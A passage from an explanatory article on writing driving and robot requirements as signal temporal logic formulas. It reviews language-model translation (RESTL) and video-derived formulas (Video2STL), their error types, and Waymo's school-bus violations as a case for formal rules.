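The formula also needs an "until" that keeps the robot stopped while the person is near. Without one, the robot could stop briefly and start again while the person is still within the distance.

### Translating requirements with language models

Engineers would like a language model to write such formulas from English. In *RESTL* (2026), Fang, Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this, first by fine-tuning it on pairs of sentences and formulas, then by reinforcement learning. The reward had four parts: whether the formula contained the right predicates, whether its translation back into English resembled the original sentence, whether its length was close to the reference formula's, and how much of its text matched the reference.

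They tested it on 2,000 examples each from DeepSTL, a dataset of sentences generated from a grammar, and STL-DivEn, a dataset of examples that GPT-4 generated and people checked.

| Model | Formula accuracy, STL-DivEn | Formula accuracy, DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 47.3% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek | 47.9% | 25.4% |
| Same 8-billion model, fine-tuned only | 49.6% | 28.5% |
| KGST, the best earlier method | 55.9% | 45.4% |
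| RESTL | 68.4% | 59.9% |

The general models in this comparison are old, so the table is weak evidence of what current ones can do. The accuracy measure is also crude, because it compares formulas with the reference symbol by symbol. A correct formula written in a different form loses points, and a formula with one wrong symbol can score high even if its meaning is entirely different.

The fine-tuned model made this kind of error in one of the paper's examples. Given a sentence in which a signal "remains" below 0.3 from one to three time units later, it wrote "eventually" instead of "always". For the school bus, that mistake would turn "remain stopped" into "stop at some point". In another example, the rear brake must come on when the radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse, but the model left out the condition that the car is in reverse.

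Fang and colleagues classify a third example as redundant, but it is also wrong. The temperature only has to rise above 30°C at some time between the second and fourth hour, but the model's formula requires it to stay above 30°C for that whole period. They also counted the errors in 100 formulas from each model. RESTL still made 15 errors with operators and 18 with numbers, compared with 39 and 27 for the model before reinforcement learning.

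Reviewers can miss such errors because the formulas look plausible. The paper's introductory example requires engine speed to drop below a limit "within four time units", but its formula does not cover the first unit. Testing a formula on short recordings already known to follow or break the rule is probably a better check than reading it. For the bus rule, one recording should show a car that stops and waits, and another a car that stops and then drives on. The second version of the formula would fail this test because it accepts both.

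### Deriving formulas from video

Some tasks are easier to show than to describe. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas from a video of someone doing the task. A vision-language model first lists the events in the video using a fixed vocabulary, such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal". If the vocabulary lacks a word for something important, the model must report the gap instead of inventing a term. The model then turns the list into STL formulas with the numbers left blank. For pushing a cube, one of the seven formulas requires the cube to move towards the goal, then reach it, then lie still.

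A program sets the numbers in the formulas using successful runs of the robot that will do the task, much as engineers mine constants from a controller model. It typically sets an upper limit at the 95th percentile of the values in those runs, then tests each formula on a separate set of successful runs and discards it if more than about a tenth of them violate it. The robot then learns the task with rewards based on the remaining formulas.

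Atasever and colleagues report how well the trained robots performed in simulation, but not how many of the formulas were correct. Averaged over four tasks, the robots succeeded at some point in 85.8% of attempts and were still in a successful state at the end in 67.0%. The corresponding rates were 81.5% and 59.5% with hand-designed rewards, and 65.0% and 42.3% with reward programs that a language model wrote directly.

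The robot clearly failed at one task, setting a peg upright, though the averages do not show this. It succeeded at some point in 59% of attempts, but the peg was upright at the end in only 5%, compared with 47% for the hand-designed reward. The formula was stricter than the benchmark because it required the robot to let go of the peg. But the fitted tolerance for "upright" was about a third wider than the angle at which the peg tips over, so the robot often released a peg that was about to fall. Every threshold came from successful runs, which did not show where success ends. A few recordings of falling pegs, or a simple calculation of the tipping angle, would have given a better limit.

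Video is a poor source for legal duties because it can show drivers breaking the law. In the scene on East Oltorf Street, six vehicles passed a stopped school bus, so a formula derived from it would treat passing stopped school buses as normal driving.

### How much of driving can be written down

The many decisions behind a single rule support the view that driving depends too much on context to be written as formulas. Even Waymo's description of its remedy, a car "appropriately remaining stationary", relies on context. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because they did not handle the loss of traffic lights properly. Human drivers usually work out who goes first when the lights fail.

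The expectation that drivers slow down around children is even harder to write down, as a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows. A child ran into the street near a school from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo's statement, quoted by Blad, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. But with the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at just under 16 mph would have stopped in time. Many parents would expect drivers to slow down by at least that much outside a school when children are about. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limit. A formula can include a lower limit for school hours, but listing every situation in which a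 careful driver slows down would be difficult.

The school-bus duty, by contrast, leaves little to judge once the context establishes that it applies. An explicit formula would also have been useful when the fault arose. The release of 20 August changed a prediction method, and as an unintended side effect the cars began to break the rule. Developers who check every release against the same formula in simulated bus encounters have a good chance of noticing such a side effect, provided that the simulation reproduces the wrong predictions. Outsiders can also check the rule without access to Waymo's software, as cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations.

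The contextual objection is a good reason not to write all of driving as formulas, but a weak reason not to write down duties like this one. It is more convincing about the inputs, because someone or something has to decide whether the lights are flashing. On 12 January, one word from a remote assistant was enough to release the car. A stricter rule could require the car's own cameras to confirm that the signals are off before it moves, whatever the assistant says. Cars would then sometimes wait behind a bus with faulty lights, and the operator would need another way to release them, but waiting too long for a school bus is usually a much less serious mistake than passing one.
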